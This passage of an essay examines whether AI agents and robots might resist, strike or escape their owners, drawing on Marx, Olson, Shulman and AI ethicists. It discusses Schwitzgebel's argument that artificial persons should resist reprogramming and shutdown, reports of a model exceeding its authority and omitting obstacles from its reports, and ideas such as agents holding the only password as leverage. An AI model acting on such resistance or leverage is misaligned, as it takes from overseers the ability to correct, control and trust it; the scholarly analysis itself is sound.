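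Petersen compares such a robot to a retriever, which wants to fetch even though breeders gave it that desire. He thinks a far more intelligent retriever with the same desire would just be more resourceful at fetching. On this view, an artificial worker would not begin to resent its job merely because it became more intelligent.

Petersen's *Designing People to Serve* allows that a robot that counted as a person could reflect on its desires and so could, in principle, reason itself out of wanting its job. He suggests that this might be about as unlikely as people reasoning themselves out of eating and sex. If it did happen, he says, it would be wrong to make the robot keep working.

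The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because people do go on hunger strike, and monks and nuns give up sex for life. If one laundry robot in 10,000 similarly refused to wash, the owner of a single robot could ignore the risk, but a company that had sold ten million would have a thousand refusing. If the robots were identical, refusals might not be spread so evenly, since an argument that persuaded one might persuade them all.

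Loving the work is also different from obeying the owner. A mild example is a retriever that brings back a shoe nobody threw. Petersen says that if nudity came into fashion and there was no more laundry, people would have a duty to give the robots some unnecessarily dirty clothes. An owner who wanted the washing to stop would be denying the robot what it most enjoys.

A manufacturer could avoid that conflict by making a worker that wants whatever its owner wants. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) imagine such a robot butler, Robo-Jeeves. He shares his owner's politics, admires his owner's taste, wants the laundry left alone if his owner does, and would gladly burn off his own legs to make his owner smile.

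But Robo-Jeeves has no steady desires of his own. If his owner changes his mind for no reason, Robo-Jeeves's desires have to change too, and if the owner dies, they have to be reorganised suddenly and radically. He also defers to whoever is logged in as the owner, even a thief with the password. The owner of a workforce of such butlers would therefore be safe from revolt but very vulnerable to a coup.

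Even a devoted servant may do things that nobody asked for. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, takes Klara, the narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021), as his model of a happy artificial servant. She lives for Josie, the sick girl she was bought for, and Schwitzgebel remarks that she will not be leading the robot revolution. He also mentions that she commits one minor act of vandalism for Josie's sake. Klara wrecks a polluting machine in the street because she believes it is keeping the Sun from helping Josie. This isn't resistance, since she is trying to serve, but it still harms the machine's owner.

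### What a self-respecting worker would do

Schwitzgebel and Garza think it would be wrong to make a Robo-Jeeves, a willing robot servant, if he had the moral standing of a human being. They propose that makers give such an AI a proper sense of its own worth and time to explore other values and perhaps reject the ones it started with. Bales (2024) likewise argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that designing AIs with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy.

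Schwitzgebel and Garza expect companies to be tempted to build cheerful, self-sacrificing servants, and they object to such designs largely because the servants would never object on their own behalf. They do not predict a revolt, but they admit that an AI free to choose its own values might be much less useful, and much more dangerous to people, than one whose values stay fixed.

In his later paper, Schwitzgebel goes further and says that artificial persons "must be given the liberty to rebel". He says that if their owners treat them badly enough, they should be inclined to resist reprogramming and shutdown, by force if necessary.

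A worker with this liberty might never use it. Schwitzgebel describes a man named Cam, who has cleaned up the student cafeteria at his university since graduating in the 1980s. Cam likes the work, chats with professors and spends his weekends riding his motorcycle through the desert. A robot that chose such a life for similar reasons would be a good employee, though it would quit if its conditions became bad enough. Schwitzgebel and Garza also imagine a space probe that grows up among other robots, considers other ways to live and still decides to fly into the Sun for science.

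If companies followed this advice, the chance of resistance would depend largely on how they treated their machines, roughly as it does for employers of humans. A company seems to have little reason to follow it voluntarily, because it would be selling workers that might resign while its competitors sold workers that never would. A law could require all companies to follow it, but they could avoid the law by building machines without human-like moral standing. Schwitzgebel would be content with that. Where nobody can tell whether a machine would have such standing, he recommends not building an obedient version.

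Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, had already given similar advice for different reasons. By the title of her chapter she means that robots should be servants people own, and she is emphatic that they should not be persons. Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, says that builders have a duty to make robots to which their owners owe nothing. Builders should mass-produce the bodies and keep copies of the memories elsewhere, so that nobody hesitates between saving a human and saving a robot from a fire. A robot could report damage without suffering from it, unlike the ones that Dr Gall altered in *R.U.R.*

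Bryson also thinks a robot could fail to get what it wants without minding. Unless someone programs it to find failure distressing, it can treat failure as a planning problem. A robot built to her specification would have nothing to lose and no grievance, so it would have no reason to revolt on its own behalf.

But a robot that treats every obstacle as a planning problem may treat its owner's restrictions the same way. If a job requires something from a locked storeroom, the robot will look for another way in. It doesn't resent the lock, but it has no reason to respect it unless its builders have supplied one.

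Bryson would reply that builders can supply one, because all of a robot's goals come from people, even when people only decide how the robot acquires its intelligence. That is a good reason to hold builders responsible for what the robot does, but it does not ensure that the robot will do what they intended. Developers of language models choose the training material and the behaviour they reward, but they still have to test the finished model to find out how it behaves.

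### Initiative and control

In *Industry and Labour* (1977), the economist Andrew Friedman distinguished two strategies that employers use to manage human workers. Under direct control, managers supervise closely, use threats and leave workers as few decisions as possible. Under responsible autonomy, they give workers status and some freedom to organise their own work, hoping they will use it to benefit the firm. Friedman thought that employers tended to give responsible autonomy to the workers they found hardest to replace and to use direct control on the others.

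Both strategies have drawbacks. Closely controlled workers do what they are told, but the firm loses whatever else they might have noticed or improved. Trade unions exploit this in a work-to-rule, when staff slow a service down by following every regulation exactly. Workers with more freedom can respond to the unexpected, but they can also use that freedom for their own purposes.

The owner of an AI agent makes a similar choice when deciding how often it must ask for permission. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent that stops to ask at every obstacle finishes 60 jobs a day. One that asks less often finishes 90, but once a day it does something it wasn't authorized to do. If each job earns £10, the second agent brings in an extra £300 a day, and the owner will prefer it as long as the daily lapse costs him less than that. If other people bear half of the damage, he will tolerate a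 daily lapse that does up to £600 of damage.

Managers are wary of giving Friedman's workers freedom because those workers have wills of their own, which may be hostile to the firm. An agent that wanted exactly what its owner wanted could have any amount of freedom and remain loyal. But owners never spell out everything they want, and initiative is most useful in situations they did not foresee. In those situations the agent has to guess, and the more it does without asking, the more wrong guesses it will make. Profitable work can therefore weaken an owner's control without giving the agent any wish to resist.

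Villarreal makes the stronger claim that enforced obedience makes intelligent agents "dumber". He argues that it discourages them from being creative and stops what they learn on the shop floor from reaching the rest of the enterprise. He thinks capitalist firms will accept this loss, because workers with real autonomy would threaten either a firm's profits or the capitalist class as a whole. In his view, socialist enterprises could give such machines more freedom and get better work out of them.

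He offers no measurements to show that obedience makes machines worse at their jobs, and the claim makes his prediction about obedient machines harder to defend. If he is right, a firm that relaxes obedience a little will gain on its competitors. The danger to capitalists as a class would not stop it, because no single firm is responsible for protecting the class. Owners would need a law or a cartel to keep self-awareness out of production permanently.

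In Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, software creatures called digients develop the skills buyers want during a long upbringing, but they also form attachments and opinions about what they want to do. When a company that makes household robots takes an interest in advanced AI, Ana, who is raising a digient, realises that the company wants something that responds like a person but isn't owed what a person is owed, which she can't offer. Another company, which sells artificial sexual partners, wants to license copies of the digients and adjust what they find rewarding so that they will enjoy the work.

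Chiang's story assumes that giving an artificial mind twenty years' worth of common sense takes twenty years. That was easier to believe in 2010 than it is now. Language models have acquired a wide range of professional skills in months by training on people's writing, without anyone having to raise them. Their makers may therefore be able to sell much of a person's skill without the personal history that gives Jax his claims. It is less clear that they can build models that take initiative without lapses in obedience.

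### The trade-off in 2026

OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had designed to handle more complex tasks with less human help. In late September 2026, the company cancelled the release planned for October because the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model sometimes carried on without asking the user's permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was also less reliable than before at explaining what it had done.

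The same model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is complete. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* presents the problem as a choice between a more persistent model and one that avoids unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described this more generally: "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, also quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests a fairly narrow miss.

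OpenAI's decision to give up a planned launch because of the fault supports the claim that disobedient workers don't sell. It also shows that a leading developer that badly wanted a model to stay within its authority had trained one that did so less reliably than the last. This may be a general tendency. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that out-of-scope attacks became more common over three earlier OpenAI models when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them in simulations without OpenAI's usual safeguards.

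GPT-6.1 Astra's lapses were not resistance, because as far as the reports show, it exceeded its authority in order to finish the jobs users had given it. In this respect it was more like Klara than Radius. Its misleading accounts of its own work are harder to classify, because they could come from a worker with something to hide or from one that had learned to make its results look good.

The trade-off between capability and obedience looked less rigid later that autumn, when a new model improved on both. On OpenAI's figures, GPT-6.1 Terra, the cheaper model it released in October, solved 50.3 per cent of the tasks in a difficult coding test, against 21.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Help Net Security reports that it was also more likely than the older model to stay within scope, and to be honest about its limitations and about what had blocked its work.

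Jain may still be right. Better training can improve both qualities from one model to the next, while developers still have to choose how much of one to give up for the other within each model. That choice may also matter most in the long, difficult jobs for which OpenAI still recommended its larger models.

On 17 November, fifty days after the news of the cancelled release, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, which it called its most capable model for complex professional projects, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed about as well as September's GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, or how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. But it was more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its work.

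OpenAI was therefore selling a more capable worker that was not much less obedient by OpenAI's own measures, though it reported somewhat less honestly. Zvi, however, expects the tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow as models improve, so he takes a similar score as a sign that OpenAI is falling behind. The omissions are also a problem for an owner who relies on an agent's reports to decide how much freedom to give it.

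Besides trying to make its models behave better, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September after an incident with a different model. According to Bloomberg, it resumed training only after cutting off their internet access. In Friedman's terms this was direct control, because the company limited what the models could access instead of trusting them to stay within bounds.

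## From individual refusal to organised resistance

Cutting AI agents off from the internet also cuts them off from most of the other agents they might join. An owner can easily replace one agent that refuses to work, but a thousand that stop together are harder to deal with.

Mill workers had the same difficulty, since an employer could replace a troublesome spinner the same day. Marx thought that the factories themselves gave workers the means to overcome it.

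### How factories made a class

In *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), Marx argues that large-scale industry brings together in one place workers who do not know each other. Competition for jobs divides them, but their shared interest in keeping wages up unites them against their employer. They combine to stop competing with each other and compete with him instead. Marx describes these workers as already a class in relation to capital, "but not yet for itself". They become a class for itself by fighting their employers together.

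Marx and Engels' *Manifesto of the Communist Party* (1848) describes the stages in more detail. Workers first oppose their employers individually, then as a whole factory, then as a whole trade in one town. They smash machines and set factories on fire, and competition for jobs keeps breaking up their alliances. As industry grows, bigger factories bring more workers together, while machinery makes their jobs more alike and pushes their wages down to the same low level. Railways connect them with workers elsewhere, so they can unite in a few years, when medieval townspeople with bad roads needed centuries. They also form permanent unions. Marx and Engels thought this growing organisation mattered more than the result of any strike, since most victories were temporary.

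Some of this applies to artificial workers better than it did to mill hands, since two copies of an AI model are more alike than any two spinners. But the spinners had a common interest because their situations were similar, and copies of a model can be in opposing situations. One copy may buy milk for a supermarket while another sells it for a dairy, each instructed to get the best price for its side.

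Being concentrated in one place does less to help software organise than it did for human workers. Mill hands could talk on the way home, out of their overseers' hearing. A data centre may run thousands of copies of a program at once, but running on neighbouring chips gives the copies no information about each other. Robots in a warehouse do encounter each other, but their designer determines whether they can exchange anything beyond collision warnings.

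The permanent union is the hardest part of organised resistance to reproduce, because it requires memory. A spinner who lost a strike could remember at the next one what had gone wrong and who had kept their word. An agent that relies on saved notes may remember nothing, because after a failed stoppage its owner can erase both the notes and every agent that took part.

### A shared network and a central machine

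Rodin suggests that owners may build the missing connections themselves. She cites Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who told a conference in Hong Kong in 2017 about plans to link humanoid robots through an "AI mind cloud", so that each could learn from the others' experience. Rodin argues that a network built for learning could also become a tool for collective consciousness and action. She compares the network to the connections between protesters in the Arab Spring of 2011.

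The Egyptian protests of January 2011 suggest a limit to the comparison between human and robot resistance. The government shut down most of the country's internet, but the crowds grew anyway because people could still walk to the square and talk. Robots that could reach each other only through their maker's network would lose all contact when the maker switched it off. The maker would also lose the robots' shared learning, so it would probably leave the network on until it noticed something wrong.

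Whether robots could organise also depends on what their network carries. If they leave each other notes in ordinary language, they can use the same channel to report a faulty gripper and to call for a stoppage. But a company might instead collect the robots' experience and use it to retrain the model they all run on. The robots would then not be sending each other messages, but a habit could still spread. Suppose one robot reports a fault whenever it has to lift something heavy, and the training mistakenly rewards this. After the next update, the whole fleet might do the same, which would look like a strike from outside even though the robots had not agreed to one.

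Rodin also finds the beginnings of a collective identity in humanoid robots such as Sophia, which have names, apparent ages and genders, and describe themselves as robots in contrast to humans. This is weak evidence, because their makers gave them these traits and self-descriptions. Mill hands also knew they were mill hands long before they joined unions, so a shared identity does not by itself amount to organised resistance.

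The film revolts that Rodin classes as coups need no collective action. To explain them, she uses Marx's description of factory machinery, which has a motor, a mechanism that transmits its power, and working machines that do the job. When the motor stops, everything stops. In *I, Robot* and the *Terminator* films, a mind takes the place of the motor, and the robots are still working machines that it drives.

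One way to tell a coup from a revolt is to see what happens when the leader is removed. In the film *I, Robot*, the robots stop fighting as soon as the heroes destroy the central computer. The French seized Toussaint Louverture, the leading general of the Saint-Domingue revolution, and shipped him to France in 1802, but the former slaves fought on and won.

Companies already arrange some AI agents so that one divides a job into parts, instructs the others and receives their reports. If that agent turned against its owner, the others might help it even if they had no aims of their own. The agents would not need to organise, but this would be individual rather than collective resistance.

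### The free-rider problem

Workers who can talk to each other and have the same interest may still fail to act on it. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A strike that raises wages raises them for everyone in the workplace, including those who kept working. Each worker therefore does best when the others strike and he does not, and if everyone reasons like this there is no strike.

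Suppose 1,000 workers are considering a strike that would cost each of them £200 in lost pay and, if it succeeded, bring each of them £1,000. If they all strike and win, each is £800 better off. But one worker's decision hardly affects the result. If joining raises the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, a worker who joins gives up £200 for an expected gain of £1.

Olson concluded that large groups will not usually act on a common interest unless their members are forced to take part or rewarded separately for doing so. He pointed out that over 90 per cent of American union members stayed away from meetings, while over 90 per cent voted to make membership compulsory. He considered this consistent, since people can want a tax without wanting to pay it voluntarily. He also used the argument against Marx. If workers pursue their own interests, he argued, each has a reason not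 to join a revolution that would benefit them all, because they would benefit whether or not they took part.

But people do strike without compulsion, and sometimes they lose a great deal by it. Marx had already reported that English economists were amazed to see workers give up a good part of their wages to support their unions. Anger, loyalty and the shame of crossing a picket line presumably explain much of this. Olson's theory is better at explaining why organisation is difficult than why it sometimes succeeds, and it may not apply at all to workers who are copies of each other.

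### Copies that act as one

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers software that imitates a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's job. An employer could save such a worker at its most alert, start a fresh copy for every short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply the worker's output several times. A copy that cared mainly about itself would rather escape. But some copies might not mind being deleted, as long as another carried on with what they cared about. Shulman calls a group of copies with this attitude a superorganism.

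The attitude is less strange than it sounds. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of the philosophers thought, or leaned towards thinking, that a person would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built a functionally identical one elsewhere. He also compares a copy to a soldier who is willing to die for her country, and might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up the rest of her life.

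Shulman argues that copies with stable, identical motives "could coordinate to solve collective action problems" even where no law compelled them. In the strike example, a copy that values a gain to any of the 1,000 workers as much as its own would count the benefit of winning as £1,000,000. Raising the chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point would then be worth £1,000 to it, well above the £200 cost of striking.

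But identical motives are not enough to produce a strike if those motives are selfish. A thousand copies of a selfish worker would each want £1,000 for itself and would each prefer to let the others strike. They might still strike together if each knows that the rest will reason exactly as it does. Each could then conclude that either all of them will strike or none will, and choose to strike because £800 is better than nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because one copy's decision does not cause the others'. The reasoning also becomes less reliable as different experiences make the copies less alike.

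The economist Robin Hanson describes a society of such emulations in *The Age of Em* (2016). He expects most of them to be copies of fewer than a thousand people, and to belong to clans whose members trust each other more than relatives do today. A clan could look after its members' reputations and bargain for them, somewhat like a union. However, his emulations compete hard for work, and firms can hire from more than one clan, so a clan that held out for better terms might lose its jobs to another.

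A superorganism goes further than a clan, since its members would give up their lives for it. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson treats Shulman's paper as support for the idea that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. If copies really did act as one mind, they would no longer be separate workers, so they would have no free-rider problem and their stoppage would be closer to one worker's refusal than to a strike.

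Copies that don't mind being deleted are good at striking, but they may have less to strike about, because they lack one of the strongest grievances an artificial worker could have. The warehouse agent that only wants parcels shipped is an extreme case, because it would cooperate perfectly with its copies but has no reason to stop work. A copy with its own life to protect has a grievance, but it is also tempted to let the others take the risk. Human strikers have always faced that temptation, so it doesn't make organised resistance impossible, but it removes much of the advantage of being a copy.

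Emulations would at least start with a person's fears and loyalties. In a January 2010 talk in Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman extended the argument to intelligent software in general. The argument is harder to apply to today's AI agents, because their aims depend so much on their instructions. The copies that buy and sell milk have the same training, but neither has any obvious reason to sacrifice anything for the other.

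### Loyal copies and divided ones

A superorganism could just as well be loyal to its owner. In Shulman's account, an employer saves a promising worker and puts copies through psychological tests and staged situations while inspecting their software. The employer then copies a version that has proved loyal as many times as needed, and replaces each copy after a short time, before experience can change its values. Shulman imagines governments staffing armies and police forces this way, perhaps with one such copy for every other resident.

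Shulman expects competition to favour superorganisms because they would be more productive, and even a small advantage would be enough to price other workers out of the market. Owners would then have a workforce ready to die for a shared aim, which would make the owners very safe unless they had chosen the wrong aim, in which case they would be in great danger. The tests also matter more when workers are identical copies, because any disloyalty the tests miss in one copy is present in all of them.

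Owners could avoid this danger by making their workers different. Domin plans to do so in *R.U.R.* with his national robots, but a firm could simply buy agents from several developers and have them check each other's work. Suppose that 1,000 unrelated agents are planning a stoppage, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that none of them reports it is 0.99 to the thousandth power, or about 1 in 23,000. If the agents were identical and always made the same choice, the chance that none would report it would be 99 per cent.

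Workers may also divide without anyone designing them to. In August 1914 most of Europe's large socialist parties supported their own governments in the war, although they had promised each other that they would oppose it. Silver (2003), in *Forces of Labor*, a history of labour unrest since 1870, cites E. H. Carr's explanation that states had by then given workers something to lose. Rodin finds another kind of division in *I, Robot*, where the new robots destroy the previous model. She compares this to competition between employed and unemployed workers.

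Repeatedly resetting agents to a saved version erases what they have learned on the job, and mixing models means maintaining several of them. A firm that has never had a stoppage may decide that it can safely do without these precautions to save money.

### Scarcity and position

Even workers who stop work together achieve little if their employer can manage without them. *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (Erik Olin Wright, 2000) distinguishes associational power, which workers get from organising, from structural power, which they have simply because of their place in the economy. Silver divides structural power into two kinds. Workers have marketplace bargaining power when they are hard to replace, because their skills are scarce, unemployment is low, or they can live without a wage. They have workplace bargaining power when a stoppage in their part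 of production would halt many other parts.

Workers who are easy to replace can still have considerable power to disrupt production. According to the socialist website rs21, textile workers mostly tended similar machines side by side, whereas on a car assembly line every job depended on the one before. The line needed less skill, so car workers were easy to replace, but a few of them could stop everyone else. In *Workers' power under global capitalism*, a review of Silver's book, Selwyn (2007) adds that a stoppage in one workshop could spread to the factories that supplied the plant.

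Car workers used this position against General Motors at Flint, Michigan, in the winter of 1936–37. Murray and Schwartz (2015) point out that the company had returned to nearly its old profits without restoring its workers' benefits, and that the workers had learned over the previous year that a sit-down strike took full advantage of the close links between plants. Unemployment was high, so General Motors could easily have found replacements, but it couldn't put them to work because the strikers stayed inside the factories for 44 days.

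Software agents have almost no marketplace power, because an owner who needs more of a skill can copy it. Robots take longer to build, but this gives them only limited power, since an owner can often load new software into an existing body. When chips or electricity run short, the owners of the chips and power stations can charge more, and the agents that need these resources are in a weaker position.

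Artificial agents may have considerable workplace power. If a firm relied on one group of agents to approve payments or route lorries, the rest of its work could not proceed without them. To use that power deliberately, the agents would have to know they had it. Selwyn complains that Silver has little to say about whether unions understand their own structural power, and the same question arises for an agent that sees only its own task. The agent would also need an equivalent of the sit-down strike, some way to stop a replacement from taking over. For example, it might hold the only current password to the firm's accounts, though a careful firm would keep another means of access.

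Predictions that a new technology will leave workers powerless have been wrong before. Silver reports that observers early in the twentieth century were certain that mass production would destroy labour movements, because it made craft skills obsolete and brought in workers from many backgrounds. People began to see the assembly line as strengthening labour only after the car workers had won.

### When the replacement stops too

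The importance of replacement is easiest to see in money. Suppose that a group of AI agents handles all the orders of a large firm, and that the firm loses $50,000 for every hour they are stopped. If it can have fresh copies at work in six minutes, the stoppage costs it $5,000. If human staff did the same job and the firm needed 240 working hours to replace them, or six ordinary weeks, it would lose $12 million. (That assumes no orders go out until the last recruit arrives. If the new staff arrived at a steady rate and each began work at once, the loss would be about half as much.)

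On these figures the human staff have 2,400 times as much leverage as the agents, although both groups do the same work and cause the same loss per hour.

Now suppose the fresh copies share the disposition that made the first ones stop. They might all refuse to process a kind of order that the firm has just begun to receive. If the copies stop as soon as they start, the firm will never get an order out, even if it replaces them every six minutes. If each set works for an hour first, the firm loses six minutes in every 66, or about 22 hours in every 240.

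| What the firm does | Hours lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Starts fresh copies, which work normally | 0.1 | $5,000 |
| Goes back to an older model that it has kept ready | 4 | $200,000 |
| Keeps starting fresh copies for 240 hours, each set stopping after an hour | about 22 | about $1.1 million |
| Connects a different developer's model to its systems | 72 | $3.6 million |
| Waits for the developer to find the cause and retrain the model | 240 | $12 million |

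In the worst of these cases, the agents have as much leverage as the human staff. The firm's best protection is the older model, as long as that model does not share the disposition. A firm that had saved money by not keeping an older model ready would have to choose one of the more expensive options in the table.

Airlines have had this problem with aircraft, which nobody thinks have a will. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, regulators grounded the whole type, so an airline could not solve the problem by ordering another 737 MAX. In the United States the grounding lasted twenty months.

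If thousands of companies used the same model and it began to refuse the same kind of order, they would all want a substitute at once, and rival developers might not have enough computing capacity to supply them. The agents would then have some marketplace power as well, because they would be temporarily scarce.

The copies would not need to communicate to do this, so cutting them off from each other would not prevent it. Each copy would be acting alone, so it would not be organised resistance in the usual sense, but it could still work like a strike. The firm could get its agents back to work by no longer sending them the orders they refuse, which amounts to a concession even if no agent asked for one.

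This leverage would probably not last. Once the developer found the cause, it could remove the disposition to stop work from every copy at once. General Motors had no comparable way to make its workers forget what they had learned at Flint. If copies stopped over something trivial, the developer could correct them before a more serious dispute.

### Allies, rivals and the law

The firm in the example needs engineers to start the fresh copies that replace its agents, and if those engineers refused, each day's delay would cost it another $1.2 million. Rodin expects human agitators to help start a robot movement, and Marx and Engels thought that part of the ruling class would change sides when a revolution was near. An engineer might help the agents more than a crowd would, because engineers with rare skills have the marketplace power that the agents lack.

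Most human workers have less reason to help. Marx writes that manufacturers used new machines as a weapon against strikes, such as the self-acting mule, a spinning machine that he says put rebellious cotton spinners out of action. He exaggerated, because the mule still needed men to mind it, and by the end of the century they had one of the strongest unions in Lancashire. An artificial worker is the latest machine of this kind. A union whose members had lost their jobs to it might welcome a stoppage, but mainly as a chance to get the jobs back.

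Rival firms could help either side in a stoppage. A rival developer that offers its own model as a replacement shortens it, and owners who feared the same at their own firms might agree to lend each other capacity. But Marx and Engels say that English workers won the law limiting the working day to ten hours by exploiting divisions among the owners, and many landowners in Parliament were glad to vote against the manufacturers. Similarly, a developer whose product already met strict new rules on how firms treat agents might support those rules after a competitor's agents stopped work.

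A less respectable rival might take in a runaway emulation. Shulman expects people to have an unprecedented incentive to pirate emulations, because labour would be a much larger part of a firm's costs than any program is today. A copy that wanted to leave could offer its work to a pirate in exchange for computing time. It would then depend on the pirate, who could delete it as easily as its owner could and had already shown little respect for the law.

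Silver points out that the power human workers gain from organising has historically rested on a legal right to form unions and on employers' duty to bargain with them. Marx says Parliament had to permit workers' combinations in the 1820s because modern industry kept producing them, while in less industrial France a ban from 1791 was still in force when he wrote. If such rights come about this way, artificial workers would get them only after they had stopped production often enough to make a ban impractical.

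Some employers have accepted unions because they benefited from them. Erik Olin Wright argues that owners do best when workers are completely disorganised, and that owners lose as workers gain power, but only up to a point. Beyond that point, strong unions begin to benefit owners too, for example by cooperating on training and accepting new technology in return for job security. An owner of software agents would gain little from such cooperation, since it can train the agents itself and doesn't need their consent to install an update.

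A law could increase agents' leverage without giving them any rights. Suppose a regulator worried about public safety required an inspection before any firm restarted agents that had stopped without explanation. If the inspection took ten days and the firm had no substitute for the agents, the cost of a stoppage in the example would rise from $5,000 to $12 million. A law requiring firms to keep a different model on standby would reduce the agents' leverage. A government concerned about safety might well pass both laws.

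A judge had ordered the Flint strikers out of the plants. Michigan's governor, Frank Murphy, sent the National Guard to the city but refused to use it to evict them, and General Motors recognised the union in February 1937. The strikers could hold out only because Murphy thought of them as citizens and did not want them killed. No official today would have that reason to hesitate before letting a firm restart its software.

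## Whether autonomous machines would oppose capitalism or continue it

Even if artificial workers defeated their owners, so that no owner could switch them off or give them orders, they might not oppose capitalism, because a worker can reject an owner without rejecting ownership. Toussaint Louverture, who was born a slave in Saint-Domingue, had once leased a coffee plantation along with its slaves. When he came to rule the colony, he kept slavery abolished but used soldiers to hold the former slaves on the plantations, because he needed sugar and coffee to export.

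Machines without owners would still need electricity, chips and repairs, and a system of buying and selling would already be in place. They might continue it without people, join it as workers and owners, or side with human workers against it. They would oppose capitalism only in the last case, which also needs the most explanation.

### Accumulation without people

*Inhuman Power*, which Kjøsen wrote with Dyer-Witheford and Steinhoff, begins with the AI that firms already use. Its central idea, in Khreiche's account, is that AI is becoming part of the economy's infrastructure, as railways did in the nineteenth century. The book calls this infrastructure "the means of cognition", and a few very large companies control it. These companies still need people to clean data and watch over the software, but the three writers think the aim is to give capital "unprecedented independence from labour".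 Data cleaners and data scientists may be helping to eliminate their own jobs.

Kjøsen argues that a machine with general intelligence could occupy the worker's position. According to the book, firms would then no longer need people for anything, and humanity might become "outdated hardware". This would not require a rebellion, since firms would go on competing and investing as before while people gradually dropped out of the process.

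One objection is that somebody has to buy the products. The economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky had an answer in 1905, when he imagined machines replacing every worker but one and claimed that capital would go on growing undisturbed. Firms would simply sell machines to each other. Suppose that 100 machines wear out each year while building 110 new ones, and that the firms put all the new ones to work. After ten years there will be about 259 machines, and nobody need have bought a loaf of bread. Rosa Luxemburg and other Marxists thought this absurd, because the production would serve no purpose outside itself. But Marx had already described capitalists as accumulating for accumulation's sake, so its pointlessness does not show that it is impossible. (Whether the extra machines would contain any surplus-value depends on the dispute over whether machines create value.)

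Firms also need owners, and the law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that American company law might already let software control a company with no human members. Other lawyers dispute his reading, but a legislature could settle the matter. Such a company could outlive everyone who set it up.

The assumption that autonomous machines would compete is the one most likely to fail. The robots in *R.U.R.* pile up goods after killing their customers, but they have no rivals and sell nothing, so they produce without accumulating capital. Marx's capitalist reinvests because a competitor will ruin him if he doesn't. If the surviving machines were copies of one model with one goal, they would have no more reason to trade with each other than the departments of a single firm have. They could allocate electricity and chips by plan. Capitalism could therefore outlast people only if the machines remained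 divided among competing owners, and a merger of them all would end it even if no machine opposed it.

The British philosopher Nick Land expects something similar, but he thinks capital is itself the machine, so he doesn't ask whether machines could take over from capitalists. Khreiche mentions Land's 2014 text *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, but Land had already described the history of capitalism in his essay *Machinic Desire* (1993) as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that has to build itself from its enemy's resources. Profits pay for better technology, which brings more profits, and Land thinks this loop steers itself and uses people only for as long as it needs them. On his view, an AI that escaped its owner would still be part of capital, which would have discarded an owner it no longer needed.

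Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff explore this kind of thinking in their book, but as Marxists they treat capital as a relation between classes. They argue that firms develop AI to free themselves from having to pay and bargain with workers. This class relation began at some point in history and people could end it, whereas Land's account leaves nobody outside the loop who could do so.

Land and the Marxists also feel differently about the outcome. Land welcomes it, and sees attempts to keep the process under human control as defending something obsolete. The Marxists write that AI should produce "political vertigo", and close by asking whether communists could turn technology built for capital to other uses. They doubt that a basic income and green planning would be enough. Khreiche finds more promise, on their account, in movements that want to slow or shrink the economy.

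As Land's account suggests, a firm that stops developing AI may lose to one that continues. But a process can be hard to stop without having aims. Arms races also sustain themselves, and few people attribute aims to the weapons. Land's view is also hard to test. OpenAI's decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra looks like evidence that people can still interrupt the process, but Land could reply that the company was selling another new model the next month.

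### Robots that earn and spend

Rodin's scenario includes people, at least at first. She argues that if robots replace most human workers, at least some robots will have to receive wages and spend them, or there will not be enough buyers. Unemployed people might receive a basic income for the same reason.

Once robots had wages to spend, firms would produce more of what robots buy. Suppose a household can afford 30p for a unit of electricity, while a robot that uses it to earn money can afford 40p. A power company that doesn't have enough for both will sell to the robot, without any hostility on either side. Rodin warns that production might eventually serve only the needs of machines, with people becoming an unnecessary and disturbing element. The result would resemble the future in *Inhuman Power*, but ordinary purchases would bring it about.

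Robots that earned wages would not be secure either. An employer could replace them with newer machines that it owned outright, just as it had earlier replaced people. Rodin therefore expects a surplus population of robots, like the unemployed whom Marx called the industrial reserve army. This surplus would suit employers better than unemployed spinners, who had to eat and sometimes rioted when hungry, because a program can be stored for years without needing anything.

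Rodin concludes from this that a proletarian revolution by robots would always be possible. Her argument works if the robots have nothing but their labour-power. However, a robot that never slept and had few expenses might save enough to buy shares in a power station, or to buy one of the newer machines and hire it out. Robots would remain proletarians if copies undercut each other until their pay only just covered their upkeep, but if they earned even slightly more for long enough, some would become capitalists, with good reason to oppose the revolution Rodin describes.

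### Why contracts might make peace pay

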